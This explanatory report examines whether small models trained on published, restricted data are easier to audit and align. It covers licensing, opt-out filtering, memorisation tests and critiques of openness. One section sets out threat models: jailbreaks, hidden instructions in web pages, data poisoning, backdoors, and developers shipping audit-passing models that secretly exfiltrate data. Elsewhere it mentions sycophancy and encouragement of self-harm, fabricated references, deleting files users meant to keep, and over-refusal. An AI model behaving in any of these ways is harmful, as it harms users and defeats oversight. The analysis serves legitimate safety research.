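# Are smaller language models trained on restricted, documented data easier to audit and align?

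## What counts as small, restricted, documented and auditable

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. What it does depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. These numbers are also called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable models but publish neither the weights nor the training text. A smaller group of universities, non-profit institutes and start-ups trains models of modest size, keeps a record of the training text, and releases that text along with the model.

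People who favour smaller language models trained on restricted, documented data often say that these models are easier to audit and align. Auditing a model here means checking, from outside the developer's organisation, how the developer made it, what it contains or how it behaves. Aligning a model means making it reliably act as its developers and users legitimately intend, including in situations its training did not cover. The claim can mislead because "small", "open" and "documented" each cover several properties, and it is easy to credit one property with a benefit that comes from another.

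### How a language model is made

The stages are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because Ai2 released material from every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in order.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The developer collects a corpus, removes duplicates and low-quality pages, and splits the text into tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the actual next token probability p, its loss is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage. Pretraining can provide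 an auditor with the text itself, the code that filtered and ordered it, the log of the loss, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ai2 also released the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it drew the training mix, so a reader can see some of what the developers left out.

Mid-training continues the same process on a smaller, more carefully selected corpus. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on another 50 or 100 billion that included many long documents, so that the model could handle long inputs. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and worked chains of reasoning in the mid-training data. Training the model to be an assistant therefore begins earlier than the usual division into stages suggests, and an auditor who reads only the later data sets will miss part of it. The result of mid-training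 is a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant.

Post-training uses the rest of the training data, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and a person can read the file of prompts and answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts probability from the worse answer towards the better one. An auditor needs the pairs and needs to know who or what marked them. Another language model did part of the marking for Apertus, a family of models led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, released the pairs, the larger pool of scored answers behind them and the instructions they gave the judging model.

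The last step is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can publish the tasks and scoring rules, but the model learns from text it writes itself during training. Unless someone saves and releases those transcripts, the end of training is less well documented than the beginning.

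### Four properties that come apart

A model's size is its number of parameters. There is no agreed cutoff for a small model, and the models discussed here range from 1.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. A smaller model takes less compute to run, retrain and analyze internally, but its size does not determine what data it was trained on.

A corpus is restricted if the developer uses a rule to keep text out of it. The rule may concern copyright, the wishes of website owners, personal data, toxic language or quality, and these criteria are largely unrelated. Rules also differ in how much they remove. Xu and colleagues found that their way of honouring opt-outs removed about 2 per cent of one large collection of web pages with images.

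A corpus is licensed if the rights holders have given permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) counts text as openly licensed when its rights holder lets anyone access, use, change and share it for any purpose. This definition includes the Creative Commons Attribution licence and the MIT software licence but excludes licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. Public-domain text, whose copyright has expired or never existed, needs no licence. A corpus is published if outsiders can obtain and read it.

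The table compares five models on these properties. The group that made the Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, also made Comma. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn built Open-1B to be a model whose training anyone could check (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). Google's Gemma 4 represents the many models that people can download without learning what they were trained on.

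| Model | Parameters | Training data | What the developer kept out | Openly licensed? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1 (2025) | 7 billion | 1 or 2 trillion tokens from 30 sources | Text without an open licence | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens of public text, then about 4 or 2 trillion more with images and audio | Opted-out sites, personal data, toxic text | Collections, not each page | Yes |
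| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion tokens, largely web pages and academic PDFs | Duplicates and low-quality text | No | Yes |
| Open-1B (2026) | 1.6 billion | 400 billion tokens, about 80% web text | Low-quality text, unlicensed code | Code only | Yes |
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | 12 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No |

These are the versions current in late 2026. Comma is the oldest, as Common Pile's *Comma v0.1 Artifacts* (2025) dates the model's last change to June 2025. Apertus 1.5 continues the training of version 1.0, released in September 2025, so its corpus includes both the original data and the data added for 1.5.

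A model's size does not determine how much its developer discloses. Gemma 4 12B is far smaller than the larger Apertus, yet *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists the Gemma 4 family among models with open weights and closed data. It puts Alibaba's Qwen 3 in the same group. One Qwen 3 model has 32 billion parameters, the same number as the larger Olmo 3, so if outsiders can audit that Olmo model better, size is not the reason.

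The gap between published and licensed is easier to overlook, because the word "licence" turns up in both places. Large web corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma (the series to which Olmo's data belongs) have often come out under ODC-By, an open licence for databases. Kandpal and colleagues point out that ODC-By covers the collection and does not extend to the documents inside it, whose authors keep their copyright. The same caution applies to Apertus and Open-1B, whose makers describe their sources as permissively licensed. About two thirds of the text in the first two stages of Apertus 1.5 comes from two filtered web collections, and about four fifths of Open-1B's corpus is web text. A permissive licence on the package leaves the status of each page where it was. (A third licence, the one on the finished model, settles nothing here either. Apertus carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence,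 which tells users what they may do with the weights.)

### Levels of openness, and what European law asks for

Zingg and colleagues divide openness into three parts. Open weights mean anyone can download, run and alter the model. Open data means the developer publishes the data used at every stage of training. An open pipeline includes at least the code for data processing, training and evaluation, with documentation. Developers have released models with most combinations of the three. For example, Spain's ALIA has open weights and an open pipeline but closed data, while Zyphra's Zamba2 has open weights and data but a closed pipeline. This report calls a model fully open if it has all three.

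Even the label "fully open" allows some gaps. Zingg and colleagues apply it to a model if the developer publishes a large share of the data, so Nemotron 3 qualifies even though NVIDIA has no right to redistribute some of its data. They also accept precise lists of links in place of the text, while noting that the content at a web address can change or disappear. A fully open model may also have learned from a closed one, since developers often use other models to write or score training examples. An auditor can then read the examples without knowing how the closed model was trained.

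Other papers use different criteria. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates completeness, which is how many of a model's parts the developer releases, from openness, which is what the licences let other people do with those parts. The research model BLOOM is not open by this definition because its licence restricts use. Xu and colleagues add a further criterion, a published statement of the values behind the model. Donaghy and colleagues propose a level above full openness, "fully auditable", at which anyone can repeat any step of training and get identical numbers.

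The EU's AI Act requires far less. Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of their training content in the form set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A provider gives the size of its text data by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The makers of Comma, Olmo 3 and Open-1B would all tick the middle box, although Olmo 3 trained on about fifteen times as much text as Open-1B. The provider must name each public data set that makes up more than 3 per cent of its public data of that type, and may describe the rest in general terms. For pages it scraped itself, it must list the top 10 per cent of domain names by volume of content; a small firm lists the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.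 For commercially licensed material, it need only state that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.

The European Commission's template for training-data summaries, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline", lets providers keep secret the proportions of the data mix and the individual works in it. A newspaper might learn from a summary that a provider had scraped its site, but not whether a particular article was included, how often, or at which stage of training. Researchers could not use the summary to search the text or retrain a model.

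The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. In January 2026, before enforcement began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

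They then graded the five documents against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus 1.0 scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. These marks measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much an outsider can find out. Bria 3.2, a commercial model trained only on licensed data according to its summary, scored 87 and 95 per cent, and Blankvoort and colleagues remark that the template requires little disclosure about such data. Bria's corpus is licensed but barely described in the public document, a combination missing from the table above.

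### What an audit can check

Someone auditing the data wants to know where the text came from and whether the developer had the right to use it. They need the published corpus, with source addresses and licence records, but hardly need the model, so its parameter count is irrelevant. Licensing matters most here, but it isn't conclusive, because people repost other people's work under licences they had no power to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering; they left out several sources because of it and concede that some cases may have slipped through. Good records can at least make their gaps visible. Xu and colleagues note that they could not apply website owners' opt-outs to some image collections, because the data no longer showed which page an image came from.

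An audit of the training process is harder because it must establish whether the developer did what the documentation describes. The auditor needs the data, the code, the checkpoints and enough computing power to repeat some of the work. Small size helps here because repeating the work costs less. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors at $2 an hour each. At the same hourly price, Open-1B's 27.8 days of active training on 48 processors of the same type would cost roughly $64,000, which a university group could afford. Cost is not the only difficulty, though, because repeating an ordinary training run on other hardware produces slightly different weights.

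Behaviour is the only thing outsiders can test on every model, including closed ones, by giving it prompts and studying the answers. With open weights, an auditor can also examine the network's internal activity, and a user who runs the model locally knows that it is the one the auditor tested, whereas a company can change the model it serves. A published corpus helps auditors interpret test results. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from research on reinforcement learning, much of which starts from open-weight models with undisclosed data. If the test questions were already in that data, rewards unrelated to the right answer can appear to work as well as genuine ones. A researcher who has the corpus can search it for the questions, and the result doesn't depend on whether the text was licensed.

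One would also test a model's behaviour to find out whether it is aligned. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but refusal alone doesn't show that a model is aligned. A model can refuse harmful requests reliably and still invent references or delete files that its user told it to keep. It can also refuse too much. A model that won't tell a nurse the maximum dose of a common painkiller may do well on a refusal test while failing to do what its developers and users legitimately want. Xu and colleagues therefore evaluate over-refusal and hallucination separately from performance on safety benchmarks.

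To judge alignment in the fuller sense, an auditor needs a statement of what the developer intended, such as the public charter that guides the alignment stages of Apertus's training. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model had a final round of training on the charter that the 70-billion-parameter model did not. Common Pile's *Comma v0.1-2T* describes its model as a base model for others to post-train, and Open-1B is also a base model. Auditors can use both to examine data or process, but they can't learn much about the alignment of either until somebody turns it into an assistant.

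Developers of small, documented models say such models are easier to oversee. Ai2's July 2026 post "Who gets to understand AI?" described fully open models as essential to independent scrutiny, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) promotes the Swiss model as trustworthy because people can inspect it. Zingg and colleagues, who work at one of the universities behind Apertus, argue that openness gives little assurance, since users cannot confirm that the published data produced the weights and nobody can inspect so much text in enough depth. Someone who doubts the assurance may still want these models as stand-ins for studying frontier models, the most capable of their time. Zingg and colleagues themselves observe that researchers learned much of what they know about language models' weaknesses from open-weight models, then applied those findings to closed systems.

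## The case that documented, modest models are easier to oversee

The case grew out of *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the sheet supplied with even simple electronic components, which lists operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They drafted questions about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to answer these questions, because they hoped that answering would make the creators think. They also made clear that a datasheet does not prove what is in a dataset.

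Their two worked examples were a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews, either of which one person could get to know quite well. Corpora for language models soon became far bigger. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers leave a corpus undocumented until it is too large for anyone to document. They cited a search of the training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Outsiders could not search the text for its successor, GPT-3, because OpenAI had not released it. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers set a budget for documentation and collect only as much text as the budget covers. This rule limits the size of the corpus but not the number of parameters.

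Almost nobody follows the rule strictly. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) presents an openly licensed German corpus of about 155 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of what Apertus trained on. Even so, reading its 35.78 million documents at one a minute, eight hours every day, would take about 204 years.

The datasheet has gained more acceptance, at least as an ideal. Gienapp and colleagues include one that follows Gebru's questions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require one before adding any training dataset to their registries. But *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that, in practice, people who publish datasets mostly describe what the data is for. They say the least, and often nothing, about how they collected and processed it, which is the information an auditor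 needs most.

### The argument in premises

Different people hold different parts of the argument. Bender and colleagues supplied the preference for small corpora. The Apertus team cares about disclosure and consent, and presents the size of its 70-billion-parameter model as an achievement. Ai2 argues mainly that independent scrutiny requires full openness. Put together, the argument runs like this:

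| Premise | Property it depends on | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can search a corpus that the developer has published | Disclosure | Proof that the model trained on the published text, and search tools that find what matters |
| They can search a smaller corpus more thoroughly | Restricted data, if the restriction makes the corpus smaller | Cases where knowing the text better predicted what the model would do |
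| The developer can correct what a search turns up | Disclosure, plus a developer willing to act | Ways to trace a fault to particular text, and tests showing that removing the text removes the fault |
| A small model is cheap to retrain and examine | Number of parameters | Signs that findings from small models hold for larger ones |
| So people can find and fix its faults more easily | All of these | Small, documented models that are in fact better aligned |

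The middle column omits licensing because an auditor's search doesn't depend on it, but open licences do help keep the text available. Kandpal and colleagues observe that unlicensed data limits what developers can share, and that copyright complaints have already led to takedowns of the Pile, an earlier public training corpus. Ai2 has still published its web text, which is largely unlicensed.

The people who make these corpora tend to make this case in terms of trust. Gienapp and colleagues write that users of models trained on web crawls "can only trust, but not verify" that the text contains no benchmark questions or copyrighted work. EPFL's *Apertus* says that anyone can "inspect any part of the training process". Some users choose models for this reason. AI Singapore built a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on the Apertus model. Its representative Leslie Teo says in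 Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that openness matters "when you need to know exactly what data was used".

### Test questions and personal data

Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text, is one of the simplest things to check. When Kandpal and colleagues compared the Common Pile with other corpora, they dropped Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, because one of their sources contained it. The source also held other exercises resembling test questions, so they trained a second model without that source. Its scores were nearly the same, except for a noticeable drop on the HellaSwag benchmark. Anyone with the corpus can repeat the search, but if a corpus is undisclosed, outsiders have to rely on the developer's assurance.

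Outsiders can also see what a model's data filters cover. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes using format-matching patterns to replace email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers. These patterns do not catch names or street addresses, and the team did not apply them to mathematics and code, where they often match harmless strings. The toxicity filter removed the highest-scoring 5 per cent of web documents in each of nine languages, but the corpus has 1,811 languages. An auditor who thinks this filtering is inadequate can run a better detector over the published text and count what it finds, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

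### Checking licences across 8 terabytes

Licences are harder to check, because a Creative Commons notice on a web page may cover only one photograph. The Common Pile draws on 30 sources, and its makers could not examine every document by hand, so they looked for the level at which someone could reasonably vouch for the text.

The Common Pile v0.1 first screened whole sources, keeping only those where the copyright holder had clearly supplied the licence information. This ruled out YouTube Commons (a collection of video transcripts), OpenAlex (an index of scholarly papers) and a dataset of posts from the forum Hacker News. It also left out text written by language models trained on unlicensed data, since it is unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on such text.

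The team applied a rule suited to the material in each source. The law settles the copyright status of writing by US federal employees and of books published in the United States before 1929. For research papers and computer code, the team relied on the licence attached to each paper or repository.

The open web was harder. The team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the markers of three Creative Commons licences. Many hits were false, such as pages where the marker only credited a single image. So people checked the 1,000 domains that contributed the most text, and the team kept a domain only if everything on it carried a Creative Commons licence. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, looking for ones that publish their own material, and transcribed 1.1 million videos.

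The licence information still has gaps. It dates from late 2024, and rights holders can change their terms. A government report in the public domain may quote a book that is still in copyright. Licence laundering, in which someone releases a work under a licence they had no right to grant, is a deeper problem because all these checks rely on a label that somebody attached to the text. Kandpal and colleagues respond by being strict about whose labels they accept.

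Gienapp and colleagues tag each document in their German corpus with its licence but acknowledge that they trust the labels without auditing them independently. They argue that openly licensed German text is scarce and that their suppliers are established institutions, such as national libraries, universities and government agencies. That is a decent reason to believe a library's label on a newspaper from 1890, but it is less persuasive for YouTube Commons, which supplies 9.4 per cent of the German tokens and which the Common Pile team rejected. The German corpus also includes a little of OpenAlex. Still, because both teams named their sources, a reader can find this disagreement, count the affected tokens and leave them out.

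### Applying opt-outs to old crawls

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Corpus builders who respect the file usually check it only when they collect a page. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its pages collected in 2016 stay in the older collections. The Apertus team wanted newer blocks to cover older pages too.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues took the million web domains that contributed the most text to each of two large web collections, one English and one multilingual. They fetched the robots.txt file of every site they could still reach in January 2025 and looked for rules aimed at AI crawlers. If a site blocked those crawlers, the team removed all its pages from 2013 to 2024. If they found no file, they kept the text. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones.

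This filter treats any site without a recorded opt-out as having given permission, including sites that have gone offline. It also misses copies. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of filter to an English web corpus and then looked for runs of 50 words or word pieces that also appeared in articles from nytimes.com. Filtering reduced the share of documents containing such a run by about a quarter, from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. Much of the remaining overlap came from other sites that had republished the articles, which an opt-out in the original site's robots.txt does not cover.

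Correcting a model after release is harder still. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* says that the developers respect opt-outs "where possible" and try to meet data-protection deletion requests by updating their filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. But version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.0, so a page that the developers deleted from the corpus in 2026 had already influenced the model. Removing that influence for certain would require retraining from scratch. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors for the 70-billion-parameter model. The premise that retraining takes little compute holds for a model like Open-1B, but not for the larger Apertus, however well documented its data is.

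### Limiting verbatim recall with the Goldfish objective

Filters cannot catch every copyrighted or private passage, so the Apertus team also changed the training objective to make the model less likely to repeat its text word for word. Ordinary pretraining averages the loss over all the tokens. The Goldfish objective leaves some of them out of the average:

L = −(1/N) Σ gᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, gᵢ is 0 if that token is hidden from the loss and 1 otherwise, and N is the number of tokens that are not hidden. The model still uses a hidden token as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict that token. Apertus's developers hid 2 per cent of tokens, or about ten in a passage of 500. The model can therefore get any of those ten wrong when reproducing the passage, and a wrong token can lead it away from the original.

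Popular passages occur many times in a corpus, so if the developers chose which tokens to hide at random each time, a second copy would reveal nearly everything hidden in the first. They instead chose using a hash, a number computed by a fixed rule from the preceding 50 tokens, so that they would hide the same tokens in every identical copy.

To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain books, in the training data. Some appeared once and others up to 128 times. After training, they gave the model the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the real text. Their main measure was Rouge-L, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated texts score about 0.18 here because they share common words.

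The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. The longest unbroken match was only about 1 per cent of the passage in both cases. However, when the model always picked its most probable next token, it tended to fall into repetitive loops, and such text scores low whether or not the model has memorised anything. The team repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens, which made the output about as varied as real prose. The scores barely changed, at 0.175 and 0.180.

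In 22 of the 10,672 passages, however, the model reproduced much of the text, scoring 0.7 or more. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appeared on the web in many copies with different line breaks or spacing. One extra line break changes the 50 tokens that go into the hash, so a token hidden in one copy is visible in another, and together the copies give the model the whole passage.

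Those 22 failures deserve more weight than their number suggests. The planted passages were exact duplicates, which is the situation the method handles best. A song lyric or a much-shared news story gets around the web as the Bible does, in many slightly different versions, and such works are the ones whose owners are likely to complain. The result is good evidence that Apertus rarely recites ordinary text, and weaker evidence about famous text. (A model that seldom repeats its sources also gives less to go on to anyone trying to match its outputs to its training text.)

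All of this depended on the training objective and on developers who planted test passages and published them so that others could repeat the experiment, not on the model being small. But smaller models do copy less text verbatim. Fan and colleagues tested how much of 12,800 New York Times articles various models could reproduce. Within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, their measure of the longest copied run rose from 19.5 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 31.0 for the one with 7 billion. Respecting opt-outs had a smaller effect, lowering the figure from 23.1 to 21.3 in two otherwise identical models with 1.5 billion parameters.

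### What restricted data costs in capability

Any advantage in oversight matters less if the model is too weak to use. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the data.

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on their own openly licensed corpus beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora on every benchmark. Compared with the model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, it did better on tests of school and scientific knowledge but worse on most others, and clearly worse on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because models do better on HellaSwag, one of the common-sense tests, when they are familiar with personal blogs, hobbies and sport, and little writing of that kind is openly licensed.

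The pattern held in the full-sized Comma models. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half the benchmarks, and was especially good at code. The version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2 and others. So for the same amount of training, restricting the text to open licences reduced performance little overall.

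The larger problem is that the text runs out. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. The models that Comma matched came out in 2023 and 2024.

Open licences also favour old text. News makes up 47 per cent of the German Commons and comes mainly from historical newspaper archives, the largest of which covers 1671 to 1994. Another 35 per cent is cultural material, mostly public-domain literature. Bender and colleagues warned that language models can lock in the attitudes of older text, and a corpus chosen by copyright status seems rather prone to this. Even if the corpus were perfectly documented, a developer might not want a model to imitate it.

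Respecting opt-outs reduces a model's performance less than requiring licences, since it removes far less text. Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the pages of sites that had opted out. Across ten general benchmarks, the model trained without those pages averaged 42.8 per cent and the model trained with them averaged 42.5, which is no real difference. When 1,158 news publishers were also removed from the training data, the average was 42.6. The model trained without the opted-out pages did worse than the one trained with them on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead it.

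Medicine was the exception among subjects. Fan and colleagues took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without medical pages from sites that had opted out. Including those pages raised the score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run, the first test showed no gain and the second a much smaller one. The loss from excluding the pages may therefore grow with longer training. Fan and colleagues leave open whether it grows with model size, and more sites may also opt out.

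Set beside these small differences, Apertus's own scores look puzzling. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared version 1.0 with other models in 2025, and averaged the results over several tests:

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Coding and maths | Reasoning and following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | Published | 54.4 | 61.8 |
| Olmo 2 | 32 billion | Published | 56.7 | 75.1 |
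| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Published | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | Undisclosed | 74.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | Undisclosed | 76.3 | 80.8 |

Apertus is well behind Llama and Qwen, but the opt-outs are unlikely to explain most of the gap, given how little they reduced performance in the controlled experiments. Publishing the data cannot be the whole reason either. Olmo 2, which also publishes its data, did better than Apertus on both averages with less than half the parameters, and SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, did better on coding and mathematics. The Apertus team suspects that it set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, too low for the larger model, but it had no time to test other values. Some of the gap that people attribute to openness may come from the ordinary difficulty of training a first model.

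Apertus 1.5, released on 24 July 2026 by the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS and its partners (CSCS, 2026), has narrowed the gap. Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model heavily, told Swissinfo that translation, vision and reasoning had improved significantly, but that Apertus still trails other open-weight models on multi-step tasks. The company often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's languages, and the canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of administrative documents to the model. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering residents' questions, found version 1.5 more useful and more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information. But it still lagged at keeping every part of an answer faithful to its sources, which is the quality Liip cares about most. Liip had not yet used Apertus in a client project.

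## The case that openness gives little assurance of safety

People might accept a somewhat weaker model if its openness gave them good reason to trust it. Zingg and colleagues argue that openness mostly doesn't do this, at least with the tools of late 2026. They object to an inference borrowed from software, which is roughly that anyone can read the code, so many people have checked it, so it is safe to run. They think this reasoning works tolerably well for programs but badly for language models, even when the developer publishes everything.

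### What open source does for software

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known version of the idea in 1998, when he wrote that every bug becomes shallow with enough reviewers. Zingg and colleagues find the same idea behind arguments for open models from the team that built Marin, a fully open model, and from Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta published its models' weights but not their data.

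A user who distrusts a program's developer can read the source code, where each line has a definite effect. The user can then compile the code into a file the computer runs and compare that file bit by bit with the one the developer distributed. If the two match, the user is running the code that people reviewed. When a reviewer finds a flaw, someone usually changes a few lines and an automatic updater delivers the fix.

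Even for software, openness is an imperfect safeguard, because people can check published code but may not do so. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for years in open code that much of the internet relied on. Zingg and colleagues cite a comparison of open and closed programs that found no significant difference in the number or severity of their vulnerabilities.

### Where the comparison breaks down

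Training is the closest equivalent to compiling for a language model, but repeating it doesn't produce exactly the same weights. An outsider who retrains a model therefore can't tell from a mismatch with the published weights whether the developer was honest. Retraining a frontier model would also cost far too much. Researchers have proposed ways around both problems, but Zingg and colleagues judge none of them practical yet for frontier models.

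Repairs are harder too. A developer who finds a dangerous behaviour can train the model a little further to suppress it, but this is unreliable and sometimes only makes the behaviour harder to detect. Retraining from scratch without the offending text is more reliable but much more expensive, and even a retrained model can produce harmful text that appears nowhere in its corpus. Developers also have no standard way to send a repaired model to people who have downloaded the old one, many of whom will have modified their copies.

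A flaw in a program usually harms the people running it, so they have a reason to install the fix, and each installation leaves attackers with fewer targets. But when someone uses a language model to plan an attack on third parties, the attacker is the one running the model and will keep the old version, so updates by other users won't protect anyone from that attack.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download and which had more than 3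 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

The last difference is legibility. Programmers try to write code that other people can follow, so a reviewer can read a function and work out what it will do. No one can do this with a model's weights, which nobody wrote. People can read the training text, but there is too much of it, and it is hard to tell how a given document affects the model's behaviour. Zingg and colleagues add that this also hinders attackers, who can't be sure what the text they plant in a corpus will do.

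Because of these differences, a dishonest developer could publish a clean corpus and train on another. It could also leave a few planted documents in the published corpus to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. Some defenders of openness reply that even a small chance of exposure keeps developers honest. That may well be true of a university with a reputation to lose. But most corpora come from the open web, where anybody can plant text, so a developer caught with a backdoor could blame a stranger, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

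### Four kinds of adversary

How much openness helps depends on whom one is worried about. Zingg and colleagues consider four kinds of adversary:

- A user, who can only send the finished model inputs. This includes people who try to talk a model out of its safeguards, and people who hide instructions in a web page for someone else's model to read.
- An outside poisoner, who plants text where developers are likely to collect it, or passes off an altered copy of a model as the original.
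- An insider, such as an engineer who slips bad examples into the post-training data and has to get them past the organisation's own reviews.
- The developer itself, if it sets out to release a model that passes audits while working against its users, for instance by secretly sending their data back to the company.

Open-source code gives users some protection against all four. For language models, each thing a developer can publish helps both sides:

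| Published | How it helps people checking the model | How it helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They can run the same model that others tested, study its internals and scan for some backdoors | They can search for weaknesses more efficiently, train the safeguards away and keep their copy for good |
| Data | They can search it for test questions, personal details and known bad sources | They can see where safety training is thin, such as in less common languages |
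| Pipeline | They can review the code, including the order in which training uses the data | They can learn how the filters work and write text that passes them |

Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing a model currently favours attackers. An attacker who finds a weakness in an open model can exploit it indefinitely, because defenders who find it can't easily fix it or withdraw the faulty copies.

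That conclusion depends mostly on the weights being public, though. An attacker can alter and keep Gemma 4 or Qwen 3, whose training data is closed, just as easily as Apertus. Publishing the data as well gives an attacker fairly little more, mainly hints about what it covers and, if the developer released web links instead of text, the chance to change the content at those links. So a developer takes on most of the security risk by releasing the weights, and the security case against also publishing the corpus is much weaker than the case against releasing the weights.

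Zingg and colleagues compare open models with open-source software, but someone choosing a model usually compares it with a closed one, and their own account favours openness in that comparison. Users of a closed model have to trust the company about everything, whereas users of a fully open model at least know which model they are running, and a dishonest developer has to hide its work from anyone who chooses to look. The argument shows that openness falls well short of proving a model safe, but it doesn't show that closed models are safer.

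### What the sceptics concede

Zingg and colleagues accept the software argument for the part of a model that is software. Some models on public hosting sites come with malicious code that runs when a user loads them, and reviewers can catch it as they would in any program. Reviewers can also catch a developer who manipulates a model through the order of its training examples, since the data-loading code determines that order.

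They also accept that openness helps with governance. A regulator can check published code and data against the law, an independent researcher can check whether the developer followed accepted practice, and when something goes wrong it is easier to find out who supplied the faulty component. But they caution that unless someone can link the weights to the published data and code, part of an audit may cover material the developer never used. Government approval also inspires trust even when the audit behind it was poor.

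Of the benefits claimed for openness, skeptics dispute independence from suppliers least. Nobody can take away a model that a user has downloaded and has the hardware to run. In 2026 the US government used export controls to temporarily suspend access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a ministry that had built a service on either would have had to find a replacement. Users need only the weights to get this independence. But the benefit fades as newer models overtake the downloaded one, and a country that can't train its own models will depend on others for the next version.

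### Legal exposure

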